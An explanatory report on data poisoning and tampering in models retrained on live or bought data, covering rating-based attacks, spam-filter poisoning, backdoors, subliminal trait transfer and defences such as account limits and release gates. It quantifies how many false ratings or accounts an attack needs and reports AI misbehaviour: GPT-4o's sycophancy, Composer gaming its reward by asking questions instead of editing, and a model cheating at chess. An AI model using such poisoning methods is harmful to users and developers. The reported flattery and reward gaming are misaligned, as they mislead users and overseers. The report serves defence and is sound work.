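Voting also delays the response to real changes in the world, because a vote that withstands an eight-month attack will be slow to reflect a change that began eight months ago. If a new term comes into use this month, only one of the 24 models has learned it from the headlines, and the other 23 can outvote that model for months.

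How much this matters depends on the subject. Wang and Feizi also trained single models, without voting, on the most recent one to twelve months of headlines to see how older headlines affected accuracy.

| Category | Latest month only | Latest 3 months | Latest 6 months | Latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 54.1% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| World News | 59.0% | 46.6% | 36.8% | 25.6% |
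| Politics | 62.1% | 57.5% | 55.4% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 56.7% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 49.3% | 51.7% | 57.3% |

Adding older headlines made the model worse on World News. The countries and people in the news change quickly, and a year of old examples outnumbered the current ones. The way HuffPost filed its stories may also explain part of the fall. The site used most of its categories in only some of the months, so editors may once have filed similar stories under other categories. Travel headlines changed much less, and the extra examples helped the model.

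Widening the window from one month to twelve lowered the average score across all categories by less than one percentage point, but it lowered the score on World News by 33 points. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of a hold directly, because even the twelve-month window included the newest month. Still, it suggests that an organisation should measure the effect of older data on each subject separately before it sets one rule for all subjects.

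### Looking up current facts instead of retraining

A language model can use new facts without being trained on them. With retrieval, the operator keeps a collection of documents outside the model or gives the model access to a search engine. When a user asks a question, a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer without any change to its weights. The operator can then train on text that is a year old, most of which people have had time to check, and still answer questions about this morning's prices.

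According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads*, developers can get monthly snapshots or request individual articles from an on-demand service. A company could train on a snapshot it had held for several months and use the on-demand service for current facts.

Retrieval limits how long most tampering lasts. If someone puts a false date into an article and an editor removes it an hour later, a chatbot that reads the live article can repeat the error only to people who ask about it in that hour. The operator can also correct a retrieved document quickly, by replacing or deleting it. But if the operator copies articles into its own collection and refreshes them once a month, a bad edit can stay there for a month, so the collection needs the same care as any other snapshot.

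The disadvantage of retrieval is that new text reaches users without being held back first, as the invented ranking of hot-dog eaters probably did. Tampered text can therefore affect users immediately, though usually briefly, whereas tampered training data takes longer to reach them and has lasting effects. If the model can send messages or run programs, hidden instructions in a retrieved page could do more damage than a false fact.

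A short hold can reduce this risk too. In the English records from 2021 and 2022, editors undid half of all bad edits within five minutes and about two-thirds within an hour. A chatbot that used each article as it stood an hour ago, minus anything editors had since undone, would avoid most of the vandalism that editors catch. Few users would usually notice the delay, but many would during a breaking news story, when the operator might prefer to show the newest version with a warning. Wikimedia Enterprise's breaking-news flags could help the operator identify these stories.

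Retrieval does not remove tampering that is already in the weights. It may make a backdoor easier to use, because an outsider who can't enter the cue into a company's private system could place it on a public web page that the system retrieves. Even a company that chose its documents carefully would still have to test the model.

Retrieval also can't replace retraining where the model has to learn a new pattern. A bank can look up whether somebody has reported an account as stolen, and update that list every minute, but the list won't show whether an unfamiliar sequence of small payments is the start of a new kind of fraud. The detector has to learn this from recent examples, so the bank still has to decide how long to hold them before training on them.

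Even for a chatbot, looked-up facts stay separate from learned ones only while the company keeps retrieved text out of its training data. Before fine-tuning on conversation logs, the company would have to remove any retrieved passages or hold the logs for as long as it would hold the pages themselves.

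## Learning from users and live traffic

A company that fine-tunes a model on its conversation logs trains it on users' requests and their reactions to the answers. These records are fresh and show how the model performs on real work, but anyone with an account can add to them.

| Step | What happens | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | A user sends a request and the model responds | The request and, through it, the response |
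| Logging | Software records the user's reaction, such as a rating or an accepted suggestion | The reaction |
| Selection | The company decides which records to train on | Nothing directly, but an attacker can make false records look ordinary |
| Training | The company adjusts the model's weights | Nothing directly |
| Release gate | The company runs tests that the updated model must pass before users receive it | Nothing if the tests are fixed and private, but something if they rely on users' reactions |
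| Deployment | Users receive the new version, and its responses enter the next cycle | The next round of requests and reactions |

Attackers therefore work mainly through the first two steps, using the service as any customer would. They can check each new version to see whether their last attempt worked. A shorter cycle gives them more attempts per month and the company less time to examine each batch of records.

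### Early attacks on systems that retrain

Researchers studied this problem in spam filters and network monitors long before companies trained chatbots on ratings. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrained it periodically, for example weekly, on all the mail its staff received. They also assumed that the attacker could only send emails, and that the organisation correctly labelled them all as spam.

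The attack worked because of how the filter scores words. Before some smoothing, the score of a word w is

score(w) = (H × S_w) / (H × S_w + S × H_w)

Here S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and S_w and H_w are the numbers of each that contain the word. A score near 1 suggests spam. Suppose the set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 100 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages. Its score is 0.09. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word, labelled as spam, raises the score to 0.52. If those emails also contain a rarer word, found in 20 legitimate messages and no spam, its score rises from 0 to 0.83.

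The researchers filled their attack emails with tens of thousands of common words, so that almost any legitimate message would contain many words with raised scores. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails made the filter misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by using the filter. But the attack emails were so long that 204 of them contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages together. An organisation that tracked how much text came from each sender would probably have noticed.

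A narrower version of the attack aimed to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who sent 300 attack emails and guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified 60 per cent of the 20 messages tested.

Network monitors have a similar weakness, which an attacker can exploit slowly. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that learns four typical patterns of traffic on a large network. It raises an alarm when a new measurement differs too much from the closest combination of those patterns. The attacker controls one of the network's sites and wants to flood a route with traffic without causing an alarm. He first adds irregular junk traffic to that route, so that the detector learns to treat large variations there as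 normal.

The team tested this on records from Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites. The detector missed 4 per cent of floods when trained on clean data. Adding an average of 10 per cent more traffic to the route for one week raised this to 24 per cent. An attacker who increased the traffic by 5 per cent a week for three weeks had a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection. Traffic on the route would have grown by at most about 16 per cent in total, and each retraining added the latest increase to the detector's baseline for normal traffic. The following year, Rubinstein and colleagues developed a defence for this type of detector in *Antidote* (2009).

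Microsoft's chatbot Tay showed how quickly hostile users can find a public system that learns from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter and two messaging services in March 2016, after stress tests and user studies. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the company suspended Tay's Twitter account within 16 hours, by which time Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some praising Hitler.

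It is less clear how much of this Tay had learned. CNN (2016) reported that users could tell the bot to repeat whatever they said, which requires no change to a model's weights. According to a case study by the security organisation MITRE, reproduced in PromptRiskDB, Tay also learned the language and used it unprompted with innocent users. Tay is therefore strong evidence that hostile users may arrive within hours, but weaker evidence of how quickly a model learns from them.

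### Cursor's coding models

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published two unusually detailed accounts of live learning. The first concerns Tab, a model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect users' reactions to it. Jain wrote that most other language model providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid raters, and released a new model only every few months.

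Cursor trains Tab by reinforcement learning, which assigns a reward to each output and adjusts the weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. In a simplified version of its scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

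The model therefore learns to show suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. The new version interrupted programmers with 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and the acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If that increase is relative, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

The same formula can illustrate what an attacker would need. Suppose honest users accept a bad suggestion 10 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is −0.15. Hostile users who always accept it would have to account for more than one in six of its appearances to make the reward positive. That would take about 12,000 hostile acceptances for a suggestion that honest users see 60,000 times in a cycle, but only about 12 for one they see 60 times. Rarely used programming tools would then be much easier to target than popular ones. Cursor's actual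 reward is more complicated, and the attacker would also need the model to make the bad suggestion in the first place.

The second account, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026), describes how Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts them into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases the new version if it finds no significant loss of quality.

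In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. These figures, which are Cursor's own, suggest that training on real use helps. Neither account compares updates every few hours with updates every week, so it isn't clear how much Cursor would lose by waiting a day to check the data.

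Jackson and colleagues do give a technical reason for speed. The training method estimates how to change the weights from

average of R × ∇ log π(a|s)

where R is the reward, π(a|s) is the probability that the model produces output a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that output more likely. As Jain explains, the estimate is reliable only if the outputs came from the version that the company is now updating. Older data makes training harder, and Jackson and colleagues warn that it also makes the model more likely to overdo a behaviour that has stopped being useful.

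A hold period is therefore a bigger drawback here than it would be for a web crawl. If Cursor held Composer's data for a day while still releasing a version every five hours, it would train each new version on outputs from about five releases earlier. It could avoid this by keeping one version in service all day, but users would then get one update a day instead of four or five.

Composer also learned two unwanted behaviours with no known attacker involved. First, Cursor had been discarding interactions in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. A broken request on a difficult task therefore never received a penalty, and training made such requests more common. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Second, the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead of editing. The share of responses with edits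 fell until Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

The first failure shows a risk of filtering live data for tampering. If a company discards every interaction that looks suspicious, training cannot penalise the model for its outputs in those interactions, so the company may have to correct some of the records and keep them. Neither of Cursor's accounts discusses users who deliberately give false reactions, so they don't show how well Cursor's release tests would catch such an attack.

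### Planting false claims through ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what a hostile user could do with only an ordinary account. The attacker can choose what to ask and how to rate the response, but cannot write the response or alter the training data directly. Instead, the attacker gets the model to produce both a false answer and a correct one, then rates the false one up and the correct one down. The researchers confirmed that models will produce the false text on request often enough for this to work; GPT-5 did so 43 per cent of the time.

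The researchers tested the effect of such ratings on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on another open model of the same size. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 rated responses in the training set were the attacker's, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. After preference tuning, they asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. Before the attack, it chose the false one 5 per cent of the time. This rose to 51 per cent with the simpler form of the attack, and to 65 per cent when the attacker's requests also included the question he wanted to influence.

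The number of false ratings mattered more than their share of the data. In tests with false financial news, the untampered model chose the false statement 34 per cent of the time, because small models often guess at such questions. With 200 false ratings in a set of 2,000, the figure was 80.7 per cent. With 100 false ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, it was still 73 per cent, although the false ratings' share had fallen from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Souly and colleagues found a similar fixed-count pattern with planted documents. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings of unrelated answers do little to train the model to reject the false claim.

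The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, which is how most people use a chatbot.

| Aim of the attack | False ratings and total | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| False facts, larger attack | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |
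| Insecure computer code | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |

Even training on sets of 5,000 ratings, 40 per cent of them false, did not make the model repeat false facts in free-form answers. The attack on code was much more effective, making 60 per cent of the model's programs leave out a standard security check when connecting to a website. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. On this evidence, tampering is a greater risk for a company that trains a coding assistant on ratings than for one that runs a general question-answering service.

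The training method also made a large difference. The results above came from KTO, a form of preference tuning that uses separate positive and negative ratings. With DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the attack on facts about the invented animal succeeded 11 per cent of the time in multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent in free answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects of the two methods comparable, but 11 per cent is far below the 51 to 65 per cent seen with KTO. DPO does not completely remove the weakness, but the choice of training method may be a useful defence.

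Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of examples, relied mainly on one training method and used open models, while commercial services may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine. They also put the false ratings straight into the training set, whereas on a real service the ratings would first have to pass any checks the company applied. But a company could not rely on tests of general ability to catch the damage, because the tampered models scored about the same as before on a short test of general knowledge.

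### When honest ratings make a model worse

Ratings can make a model worse even when nobody is trying to tamper with it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

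In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

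The update then passed OpenAI's release checks. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of reaction that OpenAI had just added to training. This was a basic weakness. If users like flattery, a model trained to get their approval will flatter them, and their approval in a trial will make the model look better. A release gate needs at least some evidence from a source not used in training.

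Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about live learning. They argue that real users expose a model that exploits flaws in its reward, because people who are trying to get work done notice when it fails. This is plausible for code, since programmers soon notice when a program doesn't run. It is less convincing for personal advice, where users may rate a pleasant but bad answer highly long before they suffer any consequences. Relying on users to notice failures also offers limited protection against insecure code, which can run well.

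### Telling drift from an attack

A company that retrains on live data has to decide which changes to learn from. As a rule of thumb, the NSA's guidance treats gradual change as more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change as more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick and significant results.

An attack of this kind came to light in 2020, when researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the case, someone had submitted many altered versions of the same program to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. Some versions could not even run, but the platform's users still classified them as that ransomware. The rise in reports prompted the investigation, but the stronger evidence was that the files' code was 74 to 98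 per cent similar and they all had the same creation time.

Other cases contradict the rule.

| | Honest cause | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change | Customers gradually adopt new habits | Rubinstein and colleagues' attacker adds 5 per cent more traffic each week |
| Abrupt change | A supplier of data switches from miles to kilometres | Someone floods a virus-sharing platform with altered files |

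The example of miles and kilometres comes from the NSA's list of causes of drift, which also includes a company merger. Both can change the data suddenly. The sycophancy episode was also sudden and involved no attacker, since OpenAI caused it by releasing an update.

Even if abrupt changes are more often malicious than slow ones, most of them may still be innocent. As an invented example, suppose an operator sees 100 notable changes in a year, 95 honest and five malicious. If 20 per cent of the honest changes and 60 per cent of the malicious ones are abrupt, that makes 19 honest abrupt changes and three malicious ones. An abrupt change then has a 14 per cent chance of being an attack, compared with about 3 per cent for a slow one. Speed can therefore help the operator decide what to investigate first, but it does not reliably show whether a change is an attack, and an attacker who knows the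 rule can choose to go slowly.

A fixed reference helps against slow attacks. Suppose a network monitor raises an alarm when traffic differs from the previous week's by more than 10 per cent. An attacker who adds 5 per cent a week will never set it off. If the monitor compares traffic with a fixed earlier week instead, the alarm will sound after two weeks, when the increase reaches 10.25 per cent.

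The disadvantage is that honest growth eventually causes an alarm too. At 1 per cent a week, this would happen after ten weeks, and somebody would then have to find the cause and approve a new reference. If the system resets the reference automatically, it will accept the attacker's traffic along with the honest growth.

### Limits on accounts

The simplest way to restrain a hostile user is to limit how many ratings from one account can enter training. If an attacker needs k false ratings in the training set and the company accepts at most r from each account, he needs

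accounts = k / r

rounded up. The table applies this to two attacks from the experiments by Hillel and colleagues. The last column shows what the limit would cost an imaginary service with a million honest users, of whom 900,000 give one rating each and 100,000 give 20 each, for a total of 2.9 million ratings.

| Limit per account | Accounts needed for 200 false ratings | Accounts needed for 5,000 false ratings | Honest ratings kept |
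|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 250 | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 500 | 66% |
| 5 | 40 | 1,000 | 48% |
| 1 | 200 | 5,000 | 34% |

A limit of 20 ratings per account would lose this service no honest ratings, and the attacker would need ten accounts for the smaller attack. With a limit of one, he would need 200, but the company would lose two-thirds of its honest ratings, mostly from its heaviest users. Those users may also be the ones who do unusual work with the service, so the data could become less varied as well as smaller.

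The limit on ratings per account must cover the whole training set. If it resets with each update and the company combines ratings from several updates, an attacker can use fewer accounts by spreading false ratings over time. With a limit of five ratings a month, an attacker who wants to supply 200 false ratings can use ten accounts for four months instead of 40 accounts for one.

Limiting how many ratings each account can give on each subject might protect the model while discarding less honest feedback. Under a limit of one per subject, an honest user who rates 20 answers on 20 different subjects would lose nothing, while someone promoting a single false claim would still need 200 accounts. However, the company would have to sort its conversations by subject, and an attacker could try to disguise related requests as different ones.

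All these limits depend on how hard it is to open an account. If a false account costs €2, 200 of them cost €400, which would stop a prankster but not a determined competitor. Checking identities or accepting ratings only from paying customers would make false accounts more expensive, but would also exclude honest people who use the service anonymously or for free, and their needs may differ from those of paying customers.

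### Sampled and delayed ratings

A company can also train on a random sample of its ratings. If it keeps a share q of them, the attacker needs

accounts = k / (r × q)

With a limit of five ratings per account, using only a 10 per cent sample raises the number of accounts needed to get 200 false ratings into the training data from 40 to an average of 400. It also removes 90 per cent of the honest ratings. A service as large as Tab, with 400 million requests a day, would still have plenty of data on common programming tasks, but it might have almost none on rare ones. Jackson and colleagues also note that their training signal is noisy and needs large batches to make progress, so a small service may have too little data to do much sampling.

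Asking users to rate only answers that the company selects may be more effective. In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker chooses both what to request and when to rate. If the service invited ratings on a random 1 per cent of its answers and ignored all others, the attacker would need about 20,000 requests to get 200 chances to rate. That much activity on one subject would be easier to notice than 200 ratings. The service would no longer train on the complaints that users send unprompted, which are often useful, but staff could still read them.

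Delaying ratings gives staff time to look for groups of accounts that were opened on the same day or rated the same claims. The hold-period formula applies here too, but delay has a further drawback because reinforcement learning works best on reactions to the current version of the model. A company could reduce this problem by delaying only unusual ratings, such as those from new accounts or on subjects where activity has suddenly increased, but a slow attack from old accounts would avoid the delay.

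### Release gates, staged release and rollback

The NSA advises organisations to verify a model again each time they introduce new data or user feedback. For a model that changes every few hours, most of this verification has to be automatic, so the choice of tests matters a lot.

Nelson and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea for spam filters, called Reject On Negative Impact. The filter trains with and without each new message, compares its accuracy on messages with known labels, and excludes any message that substantially lowers that accuracy. In experiments, the method significantly reduced the effect of the attack that used whole dictionaries of words. Each comparison took little computation because it used only 20 training messages and 50 test messages. Retraining a large language model for every rating would take far too much computation, but a company could apply the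 same test to a whole batch of ratings.

The test set has to come from a source that users cannot influence. If a bank refreshes its test cases from recent traffic, fraud that it failed to notice will enter the test labelled as honest payments, and a detector that accepts the fraud will score well. A fixed set checked by hand avoids this, but it becomes outdated. The bank can keep the old cases and add newly checked ones at intervals, which means paying experts to label them.

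A broad test may also miss a narrow attack. Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 subjects equally often, an attacker has tampered with one of them, and the company tests 1,000 questions chosen at random. The chance that at least one question concerns the affected subject is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 = 9.5 per cent

The company will do better if it always tests the subjects where false answers would be most harmful, such as medicines, payments and security settings in code. It can also add questions on subjects that have received an unusual number of ratings since the last update.

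A gate that compares each version only with the previous one can miss gradual damage. If it allows a loss of half a point per update, a model could lose five points over ten updates, about two days on a five-hour cycle, without failing once. Also comparing each new version with a fixed older one would reveal the total loss.

In a staged release, the company gives a new version to a small share of users first and expands it only if the results are good. This limits the number of people affected by a fault, but even one per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 was 5 million people. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI planned to add an early testing phase for some updates, in which volunteers could comment directly. It also committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if the trial with users went well.

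Staged release takes time. OpenAI completed the GPT-4o release on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. If Cursor kept each version of Composer with a small group for two days, it would have to give up nine or ten updates or run several trial versions at once. A company could reserve the long trial for larger changes and release smaller ones after automatic tests, though an attacker who works gradually would benefit from that exception. A trial will also miss a backdoor if nobody uses the cue during the trial.

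If a fault gets through, the company can roll back to an earlier version. OpenAI first changed the written instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced much of the harm on Sunday night. It started the full rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours to complete it without causing new problems. A company that has never practised a rollback may take longer.

Rollback is harder after gradual tampering, because the most recent versions may all be affected. If a company updates its model every five hours and an attack began three weeks ago, it has released about 100 versions since. It can roll back only if it kept a version from before the attack, and doing so discards three weeks of legitimate improvement. The company also has to remove the attacker's ratings from its logs before it resumes training, or the model will be trained on them again.

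## Bought, shared and machine-generated data, and records of its origin

A company whose users supply too little data, or too few kinds of it, can license an archive, pay a contractor's workers to write examples, download a public dataset, or have another model generate text. Each option adds variety, but people outside the company can alter the data before it arrives.

| Source | Who could alter the data | What the buyer can check |
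|---|---|---|
| Licensed archive | The owner's staff, and anyone who broke into the owner's systems | Whether the files match older backups |
| Labelling contractor | Workers, reviewers, the contractor's staff and its software suppliers | Who wrote and reviewed each example, and whether independent experts agree with a sample |
| Public dataset hub | Anyone with an account or access key that can change the dataset | The history of changes, and the hash of a chosen version |
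| Another model | Anyone who tampered with the model, its training data or its instructions | Which model wrote the text, and how that model behaves in tests |

### Archives and paid experts

Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers, has begun to buy the internal records of start-ups that have failed or been taken over. According to 新浪网's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026), it wants their code, Slack messages, emails, shared documents and online meetings, and offers run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

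An old archive has a security advantage because its writers mostly did not know that an AI developer would train on their messages, so they had little reason to plant anything. An attacker would more likely alter the files just before the sale, and the buyer could detect this by comparing them with earlier backups. But the archive contains nothing from after the company closed, and there may be no staff left to explain a strange record.

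Most contractors sell new work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a Mercor project on which several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot's users might ask, along with an ideal answer to each question and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it later. One writer had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. Her managers called the customer only "the client", so she never learned whose model she was helping to train.

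El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a similar division of labour on a project about social work. One team writes tasks based on fictional cases, another reviews the model's responses, and a third adds more information. The project has hundreds of workers, about 40 of them in the writing team.

Dividing the work this way limits what one person can change without a colleague seeing it. Hiding the client's name makes it harder to target a particular developer. But a single worker may still be able to write enough examples to create a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 planted examples were enough. At an assumed three hours per task, one person could write 90 in about seven weeks of full-time work. Criteria need particularly close review because a developer may use one list to score many answers, and a bad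 criterion would affect all of them.

Workers can also unintentionally undermine a dataset by submitting a chatbot's answers as their own. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical research. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. The experiment had only 44 workers, and the rate may be very different among well-paid specialists. Still, a buyer whose workers do this pays for the variety of many human writers and gets text from one or two models, wrongly recorded as human work.

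### Stolen data and altered data

In late March 2026 Mercor disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the company traced the breach to LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI services. Somebody had added malicious code to LiteLLM, and security researchers say the code was designed to collect passwords and access keys on a large scale. Mercor said it was one of thousands of organisations affected.

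The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, a figure the company has not confirmed. Samples the group released included internal messages and videos of workers talking to Mercor's AI systems. Biometric Update cites a *Fortune* report that the thieves may have reached datasets used by Mercor's clients. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* argues that clients worried most about rivals learning their training methods.

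Meta paused its work with Mercor. *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that by 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions over a breach of workers' personal data. Mercor called the claims speculative. The breach does not seem to have put off investors. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported talks that would double Mercor's valuation to $20 billion.

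All these reports describe theft, and none presents evidence that anyone altered training data. Theft exposes secrets and private information, but it doesn't change the client's copy of the data or the behaviour of a model trained on it. Altering the data can change the model even if nothing leaks.

Theft can lead to tampering, because stolen keys may let a thief change data as well as read it. A breach at Fireworks AI, which gives developers access to open models, led to tampering with software instead of training data. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the attackers got in through an outside cloud provider on 23 and 24 October and exposed customers' datasets and model weights. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had given Fireworks, then used login details found in the exposed material to publish a malicious software extension. Cursor said it had blocked the last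 of this activity by 1 November.

After a breach like this, a client should ask the supplier both which files the thieves copied and which accounts could change data. The client can also compare the supplier's current files with hashes it recorded before the break-in and kept outside the supplier's systems.

### Public dataset hubs

Organisations publish datasets and models on hubs such as Hugging Face for anyone to download. The owner can correct or extend a dataset at any time, but anyone who obtains the owner's access key can also change it.

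In December 2023 the company Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,500 working Hugging Face keys in public code. Of these, 655 allowed changes, and some belonged to large AI developers. The researchers showed that an outsider could have altered popular models and datasets, but not that anyone had done so. Owners revoked keys after the warning.

A developer who always downloads the latest version of a dataset immediately gets any tampering along with the corrections. The alternative is to check one version, record its hash and use only that version until somebody has reviewed the next. The developer gives up some freshness, though probably not much with a finished collection that changes once or twice a year.

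### Traits that pass between models through unrelated data

Text from another model is cheap and available on any subject, but it carries a risk that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and named subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises their experiment. Cloud and colleagues told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

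A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' mathematical argument shows why the subject of the data may not matter. Let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, when both began as the same model. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. For a small d, the two models' outputs on any input differ by about J × d. If the student takes one small training step to copy the teacher's output, with learning rate η and squared error as the measure of the mistake, its weights change by

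step = η × Jᵀ × J × d

The overlap between this step and the direction towards the teacher is

d · step = η × |J × d|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student model away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The argument holds only for one small step, and only if both models start from the same weights. It doesn't show how strongly a particular trait will transfer.

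Later experiments give conflicting results on how strict this last condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three animals did not transfer in either direction between two unrelated open models, OLMo and Qwen. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer between different models after many more runs. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted the runs in which the student favoured the chosen animal more than every control did.

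| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Gains between different models were mostly small, although the largest between Pythia and OLMo was 18.9 points. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the student got worse at ordinary language.

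The effect can also be fragile within a single model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. One student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers when these instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without them. Tang and colleagues dispute the first finding because they got transfer after fine-tuning all the weights of a small model. Both teams may be right about their own settings, since they used different models and training methods.

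A preference for wolves would do a business little harm, but in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more serious traits can transfer. They trained a teacher to answer in French under a certain condition, then trained a student of the same base model on the teacher's number lists. The student answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time when the condition held and never when it did not. In another test, a student learned from a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game. The student tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

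In both tests the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the text alone. A company that compresses its own large model into a smaller one may use such probabilities, but a buyer of text files normally doesn't get them. In one experiment on counting letters, text alone was enough to pass on the skill. After training on 11,000 of a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests, a student's accuracy rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent, or to 59.8 per cent with a different fine-tuning setup. After training on the original model's answers instead, it was 26.6 per cent.

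### What a content filter can miss

Gisler and colleagues tested whether strict filtering would stop a trait from passing between models through ordinary sentences. They had a teacher model that favoured one animal rewrite 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored how faithfully each new version kept the meaning, and they kept only versions that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They also removed any sentence with words connected to the animal. Student models trained on the remaining sentences still showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than students of a neutral teacher did, by 19.1 points for dolphins and 11.1 points for eagles. Gains for the other three animals were below four points. When the teacher rewrote sentences that insulted dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

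A reviewer who read all these sentences would find nothing to reject. Filters still catch plainly harmful text, and most tampering reported so far involves visible text. But passing a filter doesn't show that a model's output is safe to train on.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried to trace which training examples transmit a trait. They scored the data by its estimated influence on the student model's answers about a chosen animal, testing three models with three animals each. The best of the three scoring methods picked out single tokens fairly well, but for whole examples it showed no clear effect in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. A buyer using these methods would also have to know which trait to look for.

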